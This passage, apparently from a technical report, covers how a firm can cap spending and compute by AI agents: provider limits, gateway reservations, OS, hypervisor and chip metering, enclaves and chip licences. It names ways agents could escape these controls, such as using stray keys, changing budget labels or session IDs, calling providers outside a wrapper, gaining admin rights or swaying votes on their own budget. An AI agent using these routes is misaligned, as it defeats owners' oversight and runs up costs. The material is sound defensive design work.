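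The provider's meter does very well on the first of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, that it is always invoked. At least for the provider's own service, a request can't get an answer without reaching the provider. A hard limit on the whole organisation would therefore have covered the forgotten key in the shared folder, if that key belonged to the organisation. The meter is also hard for an agent to tamper with, as long as the agent can't get administrators' credentials. But the firm can't verify the meter, because it can't read or test the billing system's code, so it has to rely on the provider's description of how the meter works.

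A provider's billing system covers only what that provider sells. OpenAI can't see what the firm spends with Google, so a $10,000 limit at each of three providers would allow $30,000 in total. The firm could divide a $10,000 cap in advance, for example into $6,000 for OpenAI, $2,000 for Google and $2,000 for AWS. Apart from overshoot, that holds spending with those three to $10,000, but OpenAI may refuse an important job while $1,500 of the Google limit is unused. A shared cap needs either a meter that covers every provider or a much smaller reserve that someone moves between them.

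Sellers also earn more when customers spend more. Baker argues that a seller can turn its meter "toward its own billing interest" whenever it likes. His employer has an interest too, since he presents a view of costs across all vendors as what buyers want. His article also counts five new spending controls from these sellers between 18 June and 26 August 2026, which suggests that they don't simply want customers to overspend. One forum user suggested a more innocent reason for OpenAI's removal of hard limits, which is that delays in counting let some requests through anyway.

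A better reason for concern is that users pay for overages during the delay. PPC Land quotes Google as saying that users are responsible for overages during the ten minutes, and Google Cloud also bills any overage as usual. A seller that charges for overages has little financial reason to shorten the delay, even if it counts tokens truthfully and has no wish to cheat anyone.

Sellers can also change how a control works after customers have come to depend on it. In early August 2026, Google Cloud told customers that a triggered cap would stay in force until someone lifted it. According to later documentation, the cap lifts automatically at the start of the next month. Many customers will prefer this, but if a firm expected its agents to stay stopped until someone had investigated, they would start spending again on the 1st.

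Despite these problems, a hard limit at each provider is worth having because it covers keys the firm has forgotten about. The firm should set it below the real cap by the overshoot bound. It shouldn't assume the limit will keep working, and can test it every month by repeating the forum user's experiment, which means setting a $1 hard limit on a test project, spending past it, and checking that the provider refuses further requests.

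## Metering in a gateway that every request must pass

A provider's hard limit covers every key, but it takes effect after a delay and applies only to that provider's services. A gateway receives each request first, whichever provider it is for, so it can refuse a call the firm can't afford before the call costs anything. But the firm has to make sure its agents can't bypass the gateway.

### The reservation algorithm

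The gateway tracks the cap, the spending already settled, and the total reserved for calls in progress. It handles each request in seven steps.

1. Identify the agent. The gateway works out who is calling from the credential, not from a name written in the request.
2. Estimate the highest cost. It measures everything the provider will charge for as input, including earlier conversation and tool descriptions, then adds the longest answer the request allows.
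3. Reserve that amount, or refuse the request. The check and the reservation must be atomic, meaning that no other request can read or change the totals between them.
4. Send the request to the provider.
5. Record the actual use as settled spending, even if the answer was useless.
6. Release the rest of the reservation.
7. If the outcome is unknown, keep the whole reservation until the provider's records show what happened.

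Step 3 applies one rule:

settled spending + existing reservations + new estimate ≤ cap

If no call costs more than its reservation, the firm can't exceed the cap, because the gateway counts each reservation against the cap before the call begins. The delay in counting and the work already under way, which cause overshoot at a provider, therefore can't push spending past the cap.

Like Zhang's software, the gateway should save a record of what it is about to do before it sends anything. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), whose design follows much the same steps, has the gateway save the reservation as well. The gateway keeps that reservation while the outcome is unknown, so fifty dropped code reviews at $0.40 each would hold back $20 until someone checked the provider's records. But if the gateway released the money after a timeout and the provider had run the calls, the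 agents could spend the same $20 twice.

### Twenty calls with $10 left

Suppose the firm has spent $9,990 when all 20 agents make a call at once. Each call could cost $2 but will actually cost $1. A plain balance check compares each call with the remaining $10. None of the calls has finished, so the balance hasn't changed and all 20 pass. They cost $20, and the firm ends the month $10 over its cap.

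With reservations, the gateway admits only as many calls as it could pay for at $2 each, and the others wait.

| Round | Left under the cap | Calls admitted | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 5 | $10 | $5 |
| 2 | $5 | 2 | $4 | $2 |
| 3 | $3 | 1 | $2 | $1 |
| 4 | $2 | 1 | $2 | $1 |

After nine calls have run, the remaining $1 can't cover another $2 reservation, so the gateway refuses the other 11. The same number would run if the calls finished one by one instead of in rounds. But if the agents gave up after one refusal, only the first five calls would run and $5 would go unused.

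A lock doesn't help if each call releases it after reading the balance and records its cost only at the end, because all 20 calls still read a balance of $10. Holding the lock until each call finishes would work, but then the 20 agents would have to take turns. The reservation lets them work in parallel because each call needs the lock only while it updates the totals.

Khan's test of parallel agents showed this race. Three agents shared a budget of $0.0006 and each made a call costing $0.00023, for a total of $0.00069. Without a lock, all three passed the check before any had recorded its cost, and the total exceeded the budget every time. With a lock and a reservation of $0.00031 per call, the total never exceeded the budget. Khan had set the model to answer almost identically every time, so the test is better evidence of how the race works than of how often it would happen elsewhere.

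The safe versions also left money unused. Two calls would have cost $0.00046, which was within the budget, but two reservations came to $0.00062, so only one call ran. When Khan instead divided the budget into three fixed shares of $0.0002, no share could cover a reservation, so no calls ran. The firm would have a similar problem if it replaced its shared cap with 20 separate budgets of $500, because each agent might end the month with a small amount left that no other agent could use.

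### How Khan coded the 63 overruns

Races like this were a minority of the failures in Khan's catalogue. Khan began with 167 candidate pages from the issue trackers and kept 110 that reported a loss, described a specific failure or contained a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. Of those, 63 were confirmed overruns, 28 were gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 were requests for budget features, and 5 were borderline. Retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 of the 110 entries. Eleven entries involved an agent delegating work to several others, which is where the race occurs.

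A second person labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels, and the two agreed on about 89% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.837 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). This is a reason to trust the labelling in general, but it doesn't validate the figure of 63. The labels they compared were fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request, while the 63 comes from a separate grouping that Khan says filtering on the labels can't reproduce. Kappa for the causes was only 0.44, so the counts of 27 and 11 are rough.

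Khan had chosen the original projects partly for their reports of overruns, so Khan also checked 20 projects chosen by popularity and found relevant reports in 12. The problem is therefore less likely to be peculiar to the original sample. Neither sample shows what share of agents overspend, and one person classified all the data in the second.

Khan also remarks that the catalogue contains no overrun that someone prevented before a user paid for it. This is to be expected, because people open an issue when they lose money, not when a cap works.

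### Estimates that are too high or too low

The code review's $0.40 reservation assumed that the gateway could count the input tokens exactly. Each provider splits text into tokens differently, so Khan's library instead uses the request's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. By default, it reserves roughly 4–6 times what calls cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean reservation was 6.2 times the cost and the median was 2.5 times, so some reservations were far larger than the calls' costs.

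Reserving six times the actual cost hardly matters to the firm in the middle of the month, when 20 code reviews running together would reserve $33 out of $10,000. It matters when money is short. Khan connected the library to an existing agent framework and gave it 40 tasks with a cap of $0.05. It completed 22 and refused 18, having spent $0.0404. The average task cost about $0.0018, so the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for another five, but the average task needed a reservation of about $0.0104.

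An estimator that learns from earlier calls reduced the median estimate to 2.1 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens brought the median to almost exactly the actual cost, but added one to two seconds to each call. A gateway could use the learned estimate for most of the month and request the provider's count only when the estimate would lead it to refuse a call.

Underestimates are worse, because they break the rule that no call costs more than its reservation. Requests with complicated tool descriptions used up to 1.88 times as many tokens on Anthropic's models as Khan's unadjusted estimate. Khan's margin of 2 for Anthropic barely covered the difference. A Python simulation of the same method used a cruder estimate and overspent with two of the three providers tested.

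Khan's guarantee doesn't cover hidden reasoning tokens, which Khan puts at 5–50 times the visible answer. If the code review's 3,000 visible tokens came with that many hidden ones, the call would cost between about $0.65 and $4, more than the $0.40 reserved. For models whose output limit doesn't cover hidden tokens, Khan recommends setting the provider's separate limit on reasoning and including that amount in the reservation. At the example's prices, an allowance of 10,000 reasoning tokens would add $0.25 to the reservation.

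A good estimate can't prevent overspending if the provider then underreports usage. Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, all 1,000 sessions went over, by 138% on average. After each false report, the gateway's ledger released too much of the reservation, and later calls spent the excess. In a matching simulation, comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls cut the average overspend to 23%. This works only if the provider supplies accurate billing data that quickly, which it may not.

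### Quotas in telephone networks

Mobile networks had a version of this problem long before AI agents. A prepaid customer may start a download without enough credit to finish it, and the network has to stop the download before it gives away service. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), published as RFC 8506, sets out the current internet standard for handling this. It defines credit control as checking that credit is available, reserving some, deducting the cost once the service is complete, and refunding whatever the customer didn't use.

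For a long session, the network reserves money in stages instead of estimating the whole cost in advance. Its equipment requests a quota from a credit server, which reserves the money for that quota. When the equipment needs more, it reports how much the customer has used and requests another quota. A final report closes the session. If a customer with $3 starts a video call and the server grants $1 at a time, the other $2 stays available for messages or a second service until the call needs it.

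Quotas would suit an agent's long research task, which might cost $4 or $50 depending on what the agent finds. Granting $5 at a time, instead of reserving $50 at the start, would leave more money available to other agents. The gateway would consult the central ledger once for every $5 instead of once for every call. This is especially useful if the firm runs several copies of the gateway, because each copy can admit calls against its own quota. The cap holds as long as the ledger never grants more than remains. A copy with an unspent quota can keep working while the ledger is briefly unavailable.

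The drawback is that quotas can tie up money that agents aren't using. If 20 agents each have a $5 quota, as much as $100 is reserved, which could leave one agent waiting on the last day of the month while another does nothing. ManualsLib's *Gy Interface Support* explains that in telecoms a quota can have an idle timeout, after which the equipment must ask for authorisation again, and that the equipment can return units it has reserved.

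In the standard that Bertz and colleagues describe, the network's equipment monitors the quota, not the customer's phone. The firm should likewise give the quota to the gateway rather than the agent. The standard also makes one component responsible for detecting duplicate reports, so that the customer isn't charged twice when a message is resent. A gateway that resends usage reports after a lost connection needs the same protection.

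A network can stop a download partway through, but a provider normally runs a model call until the answer is finished or reaches its limit. The firm could get the same effect by splitting one long answer into several short requests, but it would have to send the input again each time. In the code review, the input accounts for $0.20 of the $0.275.

### What can still exceed the cap in four designs

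Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a gateway called AI Gateway. Cloudflare (2026) announced dollar limits for it in June. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the gateway compares past spending with every relevant limit before it sends a request, but adds the request's cost only after it completes. Cloudflare calls the limits "eventually consistent" and warns that a burst of parallel requests can briefly exceed them. In the example with $10 left, all 20 calls might pass.

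Cloudflare's cost figures are also estimates, and its spending limits apply only to models with known prices. Customers can switch to a cheaper model once they reach the limit instead of blocking requests. That may be better for the agents' work, but spending continues, so the cheaper model needs a limit too.

LiteLLM, a gateway that firms can run themselves, can cap the dollars spent in each agent session. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a similar sequence, in which the gateway checks the session's accumulated spending before a call and adds the new cost after the call succeeds. The guide's sample error message shows spending of $5.0032 against a $5.00 cap. In Khan's test of LiteLLM, configured to check spending after calls, spending also exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Microsoft lists spend reservation among LiteLLM's features, so some configurations may be stricter. A firm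 should find out which check its version applies.

The software around the check can also fail. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that without a database the overall budget fails open, with only a warning in the log at startup. In some older versions, each copy of the gateway could also keep its own period for a model's budget. Newer versions share these periods through the database, where spending usually takes up to about 20 seconds to appear. At the $600 an hour reported in the earlier overrun, 20 seconds of spending comes to about $3.30. The release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.84.4* describe a fault in the job that resets budgets for a new period. The fault briefly let some keys bypass their limits, and a test in the middle of the month would not have found it.

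Microsoft's TokenOps puts the check in a wrapper around the software an agent uses to call models. Its developers argue that ordinary gateways count usage by key, but one agent run may use several keys and services. TokenOps gives the whole run one ID and one budget. As the run approaches its budget, TokenOps can switch to a cheaper model or shorten the next answer, and it halts the run at the limit.

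An early version of TokenOps had a bug that shows why the total must be kept in one place. A research agent and a summarising agent shared a $2 budget, but each process kept its own count starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 while passing every local check. The developers fixed this with a shared ledger, but by default each process still reads a local copy and updates the shared total after the call, which allows a race. A strict mode reads the shared ledger before every call and fails closed. Microsoft doesn't say whether strict mode checks and reserves the budget in one atomic step. If it doesn't, two calls could still read the same balance.

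In Microsoft's own trials, average spending per run fell from $0.068 with no controls to $0.014, and 26 of 27 runs finished within the cap, up from 18. The savings came partly from using cheaper models and stopping loops, so they don't measure how accurate the cap is.

Chen and colleagues use full reservations and add protection against repeated attempts. Trusted software divides a task into fixed steps before the agent starts, and each step gets one budget. Retrying, restarting or renaming the agent doesn't earn another. Recovery from failures draws on a separate pool that can't be refilled. Without these limits, an attacker who could make a tool return errors might keep an agent using resources indefinitely by getting it a fresh budget after every failure.

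When Chen and colleagues hid 512 kilobytes of junk text in a tool's reply, their agent used 77% fewer tokens than one without these controls. With false timeout errors, it used only 5% fewer. In the hardest test of repeated junk text, their agent completed 43% of tasks, while the other completed 57%. On ordinary tasks, the two agents had similar success rates and token use. The other agent had no budget, so the experiments didn't test whether this elaborate design does better than a simple gateway with reservations.

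| Design | Where and when it checks | What can still exceed the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | at the gateway, against past spending | parallel calls; wrong or missing prices |
| LiteLLM session cap | at the gateway, against past spending | the call that crosses the cap; parallel calls; a new session ID |
| TokenOps, default | in a wrapper, against a local copy | parallel calls in different processes; calls outside the wrapper |
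| TokenOps, strict | in a wrapper, against the shared ledger | calls outside the wrapper; perhaps parallel calls |
| Chen and colleagues | at the gateway, with an atomic reservation | a call that costs more than its reservation; calls outside the gateway |

Chen and colleagues' gateway stops the run if a provider reports more use than the reservation allowed. This comes too late to prevent the first overrun, but it keeps the error from repeating. Any gateway with reservations could do the same.

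### No other key and no choice of name

A gateway can enforce a cap on agents only if they have no credential that works without the gateway. Even perfect reservations in a gateway would not have stopped the calls in the Codex case. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the platform, not the agent, holds the providers' credentials. TokenOps is particularly vulnerable to bypass because an agent that can write and run code might call the provider from a new program that doesn't include the wrapper.

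Agents also must not choose the identity under which the gateway charges them. Cloudflare can give each agent a separate budget based on a label in the request, but says its gateway "trusts whatever it receives". If the firm set a limit of $500 for each label, an agent could change its label and get another $500, or use another agent's label and spend that agent's budget. LiteLLM's session caps have the same weakness because the caller supplies the session ID. LiteLLM can reject calls that have no ID, but an agent could invent a new one.

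A single limit on all traffic through the firm's gateway, whatever its labels, is safer because an agent can't get around the $10,000 total by changing names. For the individual limits, the gateway should take the agent's identity from a credential it has verified. Cloudflare was testing this with selected customers in June 2026, using a separate token for each agent. LiteLLM issues its own keys, which work only at the gateway. It can apply a model's budget across all of a user's keys, so creating another key doesn't create another budget.

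To meet both conditions, the firm would move its provider keys into the gateway and cancel every other copy. It would then block direct connections from the agents' machines to the providers and give each agent a gateway key that can't create keys or change budgets. Holding the provider keys makes the gateway a valuable target, since anyone who compromised it could use them all.

The firm can test this arrangement by setting a small cap and running three tests from an agent's machine. An attempt to reach a provider directly should fail. A request sent under another agent's name should appear in the ledger under the real sender. When 20 calls start at once with enough money for only five, spending should never exceed the cap.

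Some costs keep growing after a single request. If an agent rents a server through the gateway, the server adds charges every hour until someone turns it off. The gateway could reserve the price of ten hours, but this caps the cost only if something outside the agent's control shuts the server down after ten hours.

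## Metering compute in the operating system and the chip

A gateway can record that an agent rented a server, and a timer outside the agent's control can shut the server down after ten hours. But the firm needs a meter on the machine itself to record what the server did during that time.

Several layers of a computer can count the compute an agent uses. The operating system divides the processor's time among programs. A hypervisor may run beneath it; this software splits one physical machine into several virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. The lowest layer is the hardware, which includes the processor and any GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Counts kept at lower layers are generally harder for an agent to alter, but they contain less information about which agent did what.

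### Processor time and the clock tick

An operating system such as Linux switches the processor between programs many times a second. It has two ways of working out how much time each program used.

Sampling has lower overhead. A clock interrupts the processor at fixed intervals, say every 10 milliseconds, and the system charges the whole interval to whichever program is running at that moment. Suppose a test script runs for 9 milliseconds, a backup program runs for 1 millisecond, and then the clock ticks. The system charges the backup program for 10 milliseconds and the test script for nothing. Over thousands of ticks, these errors tend to average out for ordinary programs. But research has shown that programs can manipulate sampled accounting, so it is a poor basis for a cap.

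The alternative is to read a precise clock at every switch from one program to another. In the example, the system would record 9 milliseconds for the script and 1 for the backup. This takes slightly more work at each switch, but the result no longer depends on which program is running when the clock ticks. Linux supports both methods and can use them for different figures on the same machine, so the firm should check which method produced a figure before using it to enforce a cap.

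Linux can also count by control group, a set of programs that share one total. When a program in the group starts another, the new program joins the group. In the Codex case, the agent's log left out the Python programs the agent had started. A control group would have counted their processor time, but that count wouldn't have shown the $453 in charges, because a script uses almost no local processor time while it waits for a remote server to reply.

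A control group can set a fixed limit on memory, but it limits only the rate of processor use, for example to half of one processor, and not the total over time. To enforce a total of 100 processor-hours a month, the firm would need a separate program that reads the group's count of processor time and stops the group when it reaches the total. If that program checks every 10 seconds on a server with 16 processors, the group can overshoot by up to 160 processor-seconds, which is negligible. The program should also save the count on another machine, because it resets when the server restarts.

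Linux has an older limit that stops a program after a fixed amount of processor time. But each new program gets a fresh allowance, so an agent that can start programs freely could use many times the limit.

All of this depends on who has administrator rights, because an administrator can raise a group's limit, move a program to another group, or replace the part of the operating system that does the counting.

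### The hypervisor

A coding agent may need administrator rights to install software. The firm can grant those rights inside a virtual machine and keep the meter outside, in the hypervisor. The agent could then falsify any figure inside the virtual machine, but it couldn't change the hypervisor's count unless it broke out through a security flaw. The hypervisor can also pause the virtual machine when it reaches its computing-time limit. On a machine the firm owns, this is probably the best meter for computing time that the firm can set up today.

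On a rented server, the cloud provider runs the hypervisor. The firm can't alter the hypervisor's count, but it also can't check that count from inside the virtual machine. *S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) points out that a hypervisor can give different virtual machines different readings of the processor's cycle counter.

The hypervisor's count may not match the bill, because the firm also pays for idle hours. If an agent rents a server and leaves it running for 100 hours, the server might use ten minutes of processor time, but the firm would owe for all 100 hours.

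### Performance counters and GPU telemetry

Processors have performance counters, small registers that count events such as completed instructions and clock cycles. Manufacturers added them to help programmers find slow code. They make a count of compute use more detailed but no harder to falsify, because the operating system switches them on and saves their values when it moves between programs. Anyone who controls the operating system can therefore stop or reset them.

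GPUs need separate metering because a control group counts CPU time but not GPU time. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, supplies tools that report a GPU's activity, memory use and power draw. The main activity figure, GPU utilisation, is easy to misread. It measures the share of time the GPU had any work at all, so a job that continuously uses a tenth of the chip shows up as 100%.

More detailed counts are available on Nvidia's H100 chip, which already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, according to an analysis by the American research organisation RAND cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point for an official meter but also the weakest against determined cheating. Software can reach them through the chip's firmware, the low-level code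 that controls it, and their designers intended them for debugging.

| Layer | What it counts | Who could alter the count |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | processor time and memory, by program or group | an administrator of that machine, which may include an agent |
| Hypervisor | processor time, by virtual machine | the operator of the physical machine |
| Performance counters | instructions, clock cycles | anyone who controls the operating system or hypervisor |
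| GPU telemetry | activity, memory, power, operations | anyone who controls the driver or firmware |

In every row, the machine's operator can change the count. This is acceptable when the firm operates the machine itself and is worried about its agents. But when the firm rents the machine, the seller is the operator and can change the count.

### A count that the machine's operator can't change

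Tople, Park and colleagues say in *VeriCount* that cloud providers and their clients both have an incentive to manipulate claims about usage. Whether the meter runs in the provider's operating system or in the client's program, the other party has to trust whoever runs it.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area in which the chip runs a program while keeping out all other software, even the operating system and the hypervisor. In Intel's version, SGX, each protected area is called an enclave. Outside software can start, interrupt or stop an enclave, but it can't read or change its contents.

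Attestation lets an outsider check what code an enclave contains. The chip calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and signs a statement that includes the fingerprint. The outsider checks that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the fingerprint with one calculated from code they have read and accepted.

Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues (2019), in *AccTEE*, used this to build a meter that both sides can trust. It works in five steps.

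1. The buyer converts a program into WebAssembly, a portable format that many programming languages can produce.
2. An instrumentation tool adds counting instructions throughout the program. At the end of a block of five instructions, for example, it adds 5 to a running total. It then signs a statement that it did this.
3. An accounting enclave on the seller's machine checks that statement before running the program.
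4. Buyer and seller use attestation to confirm that the enclave contains the accounting code they both accepted.
5. The enclave produces a log of instructions executed, memory used, and data sent and received.

WebAssembly prevents the program from interfering with the meter, and SGX prevents the seller from doing so. A task executes the same WebAssembly instructions on any machine, so a buyer can also compare prices between sellers. With ordinary billing by time, a seller with slow machines may advertise a low hourly rate and still charge more for the same task.

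Across 29 benchmark programs, the counting added 4% to running time on average and 9% at worst. Even without counting, programs running in the enclave took about 2.1 times as long as ordinary code, mostly because some needed more than the 93 megabytes of protected memory available on the 2019 hardware. Counting in every block slowed an image-recognition program by 34%, but the slowdown fell to 3–4% when the tool moved counting instructions out of loops and calculated their total afterwards.

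The number of instructions a program runs is an imperfect measure of its work. Goltzsche and colleagues give slow instructions such as division more weight, but the time it takes to read memory depends on the pattern of access. In their tests, reading from random places could take 1,700 times as many processor cycles as reading in order. Their meter also omits most work done outside the WebAssembly program, such as work by the operating system, and it was not designed to count GPU operations.

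### The problem of the clock

Goltzsche and colleagues count instructions partly because an enclave has no dependable clock. It gets the time through software that the seller controls, and the seller can delay the response. VeriCount, an earlier meter, ran its accounting code inside protected hardware, but Goltzsche and colleagues argue that it relied on this outside clock, so a dishonest seller could have inflated customers' bills.

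Alder and colleagues solved this differently in their S-FaaS system, which is designed for cloud services where customers submit small functions that may run for less than a second, and pay for the time used. S-FaaS runs two threads in one enclave. One executes the customer's function, and the other measures time by repeatedly running a loop of known length. When the operating system interrupts the function, the timing thread detects this, discards the unit it was counting and waits. The enclave signs the final count.

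The signed record can include a tag that links it to a genuine request, so the seller can't run the function a few extra times and charge for them. On standard benchmarks, metering added 5.3% to running time, or 6.3% with encryption and a signed receipt. Those percentages exclude the processing capacity the stopwatch uses. Goltzsche and colleagues object that S-FaaS uses twice the processor resources as a result. Alder and colleagues had anticipated this overhead in their 2018 paper, arguing that some cloud providers leave the second thread idle anyway and that controlling it also blocks some attacks on the enclave.

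S-FaaS may undercount a function's running time but never overcounts it. If the seller interrupts the stopwatch, some of the time goes uncounted, which Alder and colleagues accept because the seller only loses money by doing so. This protects a buyer from overcharging, but a firm that wants to cap an agent's compute needs a count that is never too low. If the firm ran S-FaaS on its own server and an agent gained administrator rights there, the agent would have a reason to interrupt the stopwatch. AccTEE doesn't have this weakness, because its counting instructions are part of the program and an interruption delays them along with the rest of the program.

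Whoever controls the machine can still stop an enclave before it delivers its log, and neither design can prevent this. An enforcer can treat a missing log as if the whole budget had been used, just as a gateway keeps its reservation when a call's outcome is unknown.

### What both sides still have to trust

Trusted execution changes what the buyer and seller need to trust. In both systems, they rely on Intel's chips and on the service that verifies the chips' signatures. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by observing effects such as memory timing, and both papers leave defences against this to others.

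The code inside the enclave must also be correct. The S-FaaS measurement code has 731 lines, which a competent outsider could read, but it shares the enclave with an interpreter of about 65,000 lines that Alder and colleagues assume is trustworthy. AccTEE's prototype contains a JavaScript engine and a version of the Linux kernel. Anderson requires that people be able to analyse and test the whole mechanism. S-FaaS comes fairly close to meeting this requirement if we ignore the interpreter, but AccTEE does not. The AccTEE prototype also ran its instrumentation tool outside an enclave, although the full design puts it inside one.

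Both are research prototypes from before AI agents were in wide use. S-FaaS also needs a processor feature called TSX, which Intel has since disabled on many chips. More recent work often protects a whole virtual machine instead of one program. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) proposes a way for parties who distrust each other to share a protected virtual machine, but its purpose is to isolate them rather than meter their resource use. If the firm put all 20 agents in one such machine, it would still need something like AccTEE to measure how much each agent used.

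### How a chip licence would work

Enclaves can produce a trustworthy count, but a separate mechanism has to act on it. A chip licence would combine metering and enforcement in the same hardware. The idea comes from AI regulation rather than billing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a scheme in which AI chips stop working without a current licence from a regulator, so that nobody can secretly train a dangerous model.

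Proposals differ in their details, but a licence with a budget would work roughly as follows.

1. The chip generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. The issuer writes a licence containing that number, the chip's identity, a budget of operations and an expiry date, then signs it with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer has stored in memory that nobody can rewrite.
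4. The chip loads the budget into a counter and subtracts each operation as it runs.
5. When the counter reaches zero or the licence expires, the chip refuses further work until it receives a new licence.

The chip does all of this without a network connection, so an agent can't escape the limit by cutting the chip off from the issuer. The random number stops anyone from loading the same licence twice. But the expiry date needs a clock that the machine's operator can't turn back, and enclaves have the same problem.

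Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, each performing 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. That is roughly 40% of an H100's top speed for a common type of AI arithmetic. Together they perform

1,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5×10²² operations a day.

A licence for 10²⁴ operations would therefore last about 29 days. It would last about 58 days if the chips were idle half the time, and less than 12 if they ran at the H100's top speed. If the licence expired after 30 days, an operator whose chips were idle half the time would lose almost half the operations. The expiry date stops operators from saving up unused operations for one large job.

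The licence also has to state how the chips share the budget. If each of the 1,000 chips accepted its own copy of the licence for 10²⁴ operations, together they could perform 10²⁷. The issuer could instead give each chip a fixed share of 10²¹, but busy chips would use up their shares and stop while idle ones still had operations left. A shared pool would avoid this, but the chips would need a secure way to communicate.

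The unit of compute also has to be defined. Many AI chips can perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the counter gives every operation the same weight, switching to 8-bit numbers could exhaust the budget in half the time. If it weights them differently, the issuer and the operator have to agree on the weights, as the buyer and seller do in AccTEE.

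If each chip checked its counter once a second, the whole data centre could exceed the budget by at most 4×10¹⁷ operations. That overshoot is less than a millionth of the licence, and far smaller than any billing system achieves.

### Three designs for the counter

Ansari compares three ways of building such a meter. The simplest uses the counters already on chips like the H100 and adds logic that stops the chip when it reaches a maximum set by the licence. Those counters are easy to tamper with, so this design would suit cooperative operators.

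A second design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks the licence independently and can disable circuitry that the chip needs. A block would take fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks have no protective casing.

The third is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors all instructions and data going in and out. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. In a companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider adding FlexHEG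 to new chips, retrofitting existing ones, or changing only firmware or software. Ansari points out that the processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

The strength the casing needs depends on whom it is meant to stop. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the proposal, required that even sophisticated physical tampering should fail or permanently disable the chip. Ansari argues for a lower standard, under which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear material monitoring. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly wrote in January 2024 that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine them (CNAS, 2024).

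The needs of a firm trying to control its own agents are easier to meet. An AI agent attacks through software and can't physically tamper with a chip in a locked room, so much of the cost of a FlexHEG would pay for protection against the firm itself, which a regulator may want but the firm doesn't need.

### Who decides the budget: Resourced Authority

A chip can enforce a budget whether or not the budget is sensible. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose a mathematical model for how people affected by an AI agent could set its budget together. They haven't built it.

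In each period, people spend a limited supply of a special currency to support the agent or oppose it. On each side, the model takes the square root of every contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum:

support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

This gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. If five supporters contribute 4 each, their support is (2+2+2+2+2)² = 100. A single opponent who contributes 36 counts for only 36. The supporters win by 64, although they contributed only 20 in total.

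The agent may start if support is large enough in absolute terms and exceeds opposition by a set margin. A running agent may continue with a smaller margin, so that a few votes either way don't switch it on and off. The margin then determines a computing budget, up to a safety ceiling that outside evaluators set and no amount of support can raise. The budget is written into a signed licence that names the model, the amount, the period and the rules. The chip checks this licence locally before each answer, so the agent never has to wait for a vote in the middle of a task.

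The agent has no currency of its own, but it could try to influence the people who do. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. They also exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. They want safety limits rather than a vote to decide those cases.

Most of this machinery would be excessive for the example firm, where a manager can choose the budget. But Chandra and colleagues suggest a reduced version for use inside an AI laboratory, in which a risky agent must regularly obtain a new licence. The firm could copy that without special chips by giving each agent a gateway budget that expires every Friday, so that a forgotten agent would stop within a week.

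Chandra and colleagues insist that the budget use a unit the hardware can measure, and they list operations, tokens, running time and calls to tools. Including tool calls seems optimistic, because a chip performs the same kinds of arithmetic whether or not the result is a request to use a tool. Trusted software would have to count them. Chandra and colleagues also acknowledge that whoever holds the licence-signing key has the real authority.

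### What chips could do in 2026

*Resourced Authority* says that hardware mechanisms "now prototype an enforcement substrate". Ansari's April 2026 review supports a more cautious view, rating on-chip metering as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise describes FlexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules", and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses offline licensing as a future possibility.

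Several of the parts are already in use. CNAS (2024) gave examples in a second report that December. Apple's iPhone uses hardware to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses hardware to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia has offered trusted execution and attestation on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. The missing part is a counter that the operator can't reset, connected to a circuit that stops the chip.

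| Part | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counters for operations, memory and power | on shipped chips, but not tamper-resistant |
| Trusted execution and attestation | on shipped processors and GPUs |
| Licence through a firmware update | proposed in 2024 |
| Tamper-resistant counter with a signed budget | proposed; no working prototype |
| FlexHEG guarantee processor and enclosure | proposed; effect on speed unknown |

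Firmware would be the quickest route. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support a minimal licensing design within a year, if they had certain common security features. For full on-chip metering, Ansari repeats an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Even if development had begun in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034. A firm that wants to limit its agents this year will have to do it in software.

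### Purpose, price and the agent responsible

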